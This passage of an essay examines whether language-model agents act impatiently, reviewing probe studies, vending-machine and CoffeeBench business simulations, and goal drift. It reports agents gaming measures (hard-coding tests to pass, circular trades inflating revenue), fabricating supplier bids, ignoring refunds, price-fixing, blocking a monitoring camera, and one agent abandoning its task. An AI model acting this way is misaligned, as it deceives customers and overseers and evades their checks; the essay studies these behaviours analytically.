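An agent's poor choice doesn't show whether it failed to work out the consequences or worked them out and didn't use them. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tried to tell these apart by reading the activations of three open models as they acted. In one task, the agent has 24 steps to cross a grid of 25 cells and reach a goal. It sees only the cells next to it, but its context keeps what it has already seen. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded on 13 per cent of the maps. In 81 per cent of its runs, it alternated uselessly between two actions at least once.

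The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations, how far the agent would be from the goal after each possible move, measured along the shortest route on the map the agent had seen so far. They compared the probe's best move with the agent's choice. Depending on the model, the probe was right and the agent wrong at 34 to 58 per cent of positions, and the reverse was true at no more than 2 per cent. The probe also did well when the agent needed a detour, so it wasn't simply detecting the direction of the goal.

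The researchers found a similar gap in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent chooses which product to open. They estimated each product's value by running the model 40 times from the point just after it opened the product. The probe was right and the agent wrong in 40 to 44 per cent of cases, while the opposite happened in 8 to 13 per cent. The agents chose correctly only about half the time, roughly the same as choosing at random between two products.

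The usual caution about probes applies, and this one was also trained on correct answers that the agent never saw. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues had more success with a direction based on how activations differ when one action is better than another. Steering with it raised the average shopping reward of a 32B Qwen model from 0.358 to 0.452. The agents therefore probably held useful information about the better action, though the probe's direction wasn't the best one for controlling their choices.

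This is still a planning failure, because the worse action brought no earlier reward in either task. An agent that goes back and forth in a grid never reaches the goal, so it misses the only reward.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how much such mismatches cost. Their agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid it could see in full. The researchers used its activations to estimate where it believed it was, and its choices of move to infer how much it valued each position. They define the belief-action gap as

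expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made,

with both values calculated from the agent's own estimated beliefs. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure it is in a cell where moving up is worth 1 and moving right is worth nothing. It gives a 20 per cent chance to a second cell, where the values are the other way round. Moving up has an expected value of 0.8 and moving right 0.2, so if it moves right, the gap is 0.6.

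Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the agent to move before reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. They also describe three cases in which the agent correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. These reports came from separate queries, so the agent may not have registered the wall when it moved.

The fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a move can wrongly seem to contradict the agent's aims if the inferred values don't capture what it is trying to reach. Before reasoning, those values predicted only 29 per cent of the agent's moves from new positions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45 per cent.

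The written reasoning did influence the agent's actions. When Okcu and colleagues gave it reasoning copied from a different decision, its forced choice followed the copied text. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so much of the later text did not affect the choice. The grid offered no choice between a small reward nearby and a large one further off, so the results concern the link between information and action and do not test patience.

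### A year of running a vending machine

Longer simulations come closer to real work, but their results are harder to interpret. *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending-machine business, and its published transcripts include complete breakdowns. In one, the agent reported an "unauthorized automated seizure of funds" as a cyber crime, declared the business dead and its assets surrendered to the FBI, and then refused to continue. The agent gave up both earlier and later profits rather than trading later ones for earlier ones.

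By 2026, researchers were studying how agents made money over a full simulated year. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School with Andon Labs, which tests AI models in business settings. They had 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each run a vending machine and maximize its profit. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints.

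The agents paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for every token they used, so thinking cost them money. According to Soltes, their reasoning logs showed that they considered refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. They had noticed that deciding about a refund itself cost money. Soltes says that agents under such constraints reproduce the "myopic and biased behaviors we associate with people".

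Whether ignoring refund requests was myopic depends on how it affected later sales. Suppose reviewing a request costs 5 cents in tokens, a refund costs $2, and a customer who gets one brings in another $5 of profit over the year. Ignoring the request saves the agent $2.05 today but loses it $5 later if the simulated customer never returns, and nothing if the customer keeps buying anyway. The Gazette gives no figures for how refunds or ignored requests affected later sales. It also reports no comparison with agents that paid no token fee, so the fee is a plausible but unproven cause of the change.

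Changing when the agent pays the fee would make this a better test of time preference. One group could pay for its tokens immediately and another could pay the same charges at the end of the year. An agent that cares only about final profit should treat refund requests the same way in both groups, as long as it can't run out of cash. Dismissing more requests when the charge is immediate would suggest impatience or present bias.

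Soltes also says that agents refused refunds and fixed prices deliberately, to maximize profit. An agent that cheats customers because it expects this to raise its profit over the year is pursuing the long-term goal it was given. In a later run by Andon Labs, described in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached a record average final balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. This result does not show that the agent sacrificed later profit, although honest dealing might have produced a higher balance.

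Sooner and later gains conflict more clearly in price-fixing. In one of Soltes and Jung's simulations, three agents formed a cartel, which broke down when one of them caught another undercutting the agreed price. Suppose each member earns $10 a day under the agreement. An agent that undercuts earns $20 a day for two days, until the others find out, and then $4 a day in a price war. Undercutting is myopic with 30 days left, because it earns $152 in total and keeping to the agreement earns $300, but not with three days left, when it earns $44 rather than $30.

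This assumes that the other members would have kept their word. An agent that expects them to cheat has good reason to cheat first, even if it is perfectly patient. To call the undercutting impatient, a researcher would need to know how much time the agent thought was left and what it expected its rivals to do.

### Gaming a measure

Agents sometimes raise the score used to judge them without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. An agent that pursues only the score gives up nothing it values by doing this, though the easy gain now and poor results later can look like a failure of self-control.

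Suppose the company in the billing example judges its agent only by how many tests pass on day thirty. The agent writes special cases for all of them, and they all pass. The invoices are wrong, so the company doesn't get what it wanted, but the agent has reached its own goal. It gave up no later reward, because day thirty is the last day that counts. A completely patient agent with the same goal might do the same thing.

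An agent that discounts steeply but also cares about correct invoices, or one that reversed its preference along the way, could produce the same code. But if the company made the day-thirty score depend on correct invoices, the agent that cares only about its score would have a reason to do the repair, without any change in its patience. Gaming a measure may even require patience. In Farquhar and colleagues' grid world, only the agents with a long horizon blocked the camera.

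*CoffeeBench* (2026), a benchmark from Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, has six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet a performance target, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated revenue or net income. In a simple circular trade, a roaster sells $1,000 of beans to another firm and buys them back for $1,000. Both firms can record $1,000 in sales, though neither has gained any money.

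Such a trade required the other firm to agree, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused. The refusal doesn't show that Sonnet was more patient, since it might have refused because the trade was deceptive or because it had nothing to gain. Astra and Sonnet earned by far the most in the benchmark, with high margins and high sales, so an inability to run a business over a long period doesn't explain Astra's scheme. If Astra was trying to meet the performance target, inflating the figures served its goal and didn't necessarily mean giving up later gains.

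### Losing the plan

Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from its original goal over a long run. It can look like a preference reversal, because the agent begins with one aim and later acts on another. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes two forms. In binding drift, the agent still has its intention but applies it to the wrong object, as when it means to move the red block and clicks on the blue one. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the later context.

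Arjmandi built an agent whose plans don't depend on a language model's attention. The model generates candidate goals and hypotheses, and ordinary code filters them, turns the accepted ones into a plan of actions and targets, and stores it. The acting part of the agent then reads this plan. Arjmandi tested the system on games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the plan store switched on or off.

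The agent abandoned none of the plan's steps with the store on and essentially all of them with it off, so the abandonment score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. It never aimed at the wrong target in either condition, because the code handled the aiming. Each condition had three runs on one game, but the score without the store comes from only two, because in the third the system never produced the material for a plan. No version of the agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

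The jump from 0.00 to 1.00 is less dramatic than it sounds, because both scores reflect the experiment's design. When the store was off, the program still worked out the plan that the full system would have adopted and judged the agent against it, but never showed the agent this plan or carried it out. The score of 1.00 therefore means that the agent didn't happen to follow steps it had never seen. The score of 0.00 reflects code that was there to keep the agent to its plan.

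The result is still useful to agent developers because it suggests that a model may not reconstruct a plan that is missing from its context. If the billing agent chose the patch after its software had dropped the decision to rebuild, a developer could simply put that decision back into the context and see whether the agent returns to the rebuild. If it does, the missing text was probably the cause.

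Arjmandi's experiment removed the plan but didn't bring any reward closer. It therefore shows how an agent behaves without a record of its commitment, but not whether an agent that can read its commitment would break it for a near reward.

### Whether anyone has observed a reversal

None of these studies recorded an agent's plan, changed only how near a reward was and then observed the agent reverse its choice. Schmied and colleagues' agents could take a small sure gain now or explore for a larger one, but they made no advance plan to compare with their later choices. Arjmandi's system recorded plans, but its games offered no smaller reward that drew nearer. The vending-machine agents had immediate costs and possible later gains, but much else changed during their simulated year, including their cash, stock and experience with customers.

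Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, made money over long simulated periods, which is evidence against a general inability to pursue distant goals. These results don't rule out reversals on particular choices, since an agent can earn a record profit over a year and still break some of its own resolutions.

A vending-machine simulation would suit the copied-context test described earlier. On day 1, the agent could read exactly how refunds affect later sales and then write a refund policy. The experimenter could then make two copies of the agent's context that differ only in timing. In one, refusing a refund would save money today. In the other, the saving would arrive in 30 days, and the effect on later sales would also come 30 days later. The agent would show a preference reversal if it kept to its policy when the saving was distant but broke it when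 the saving was immediate, with the policy still in its context.
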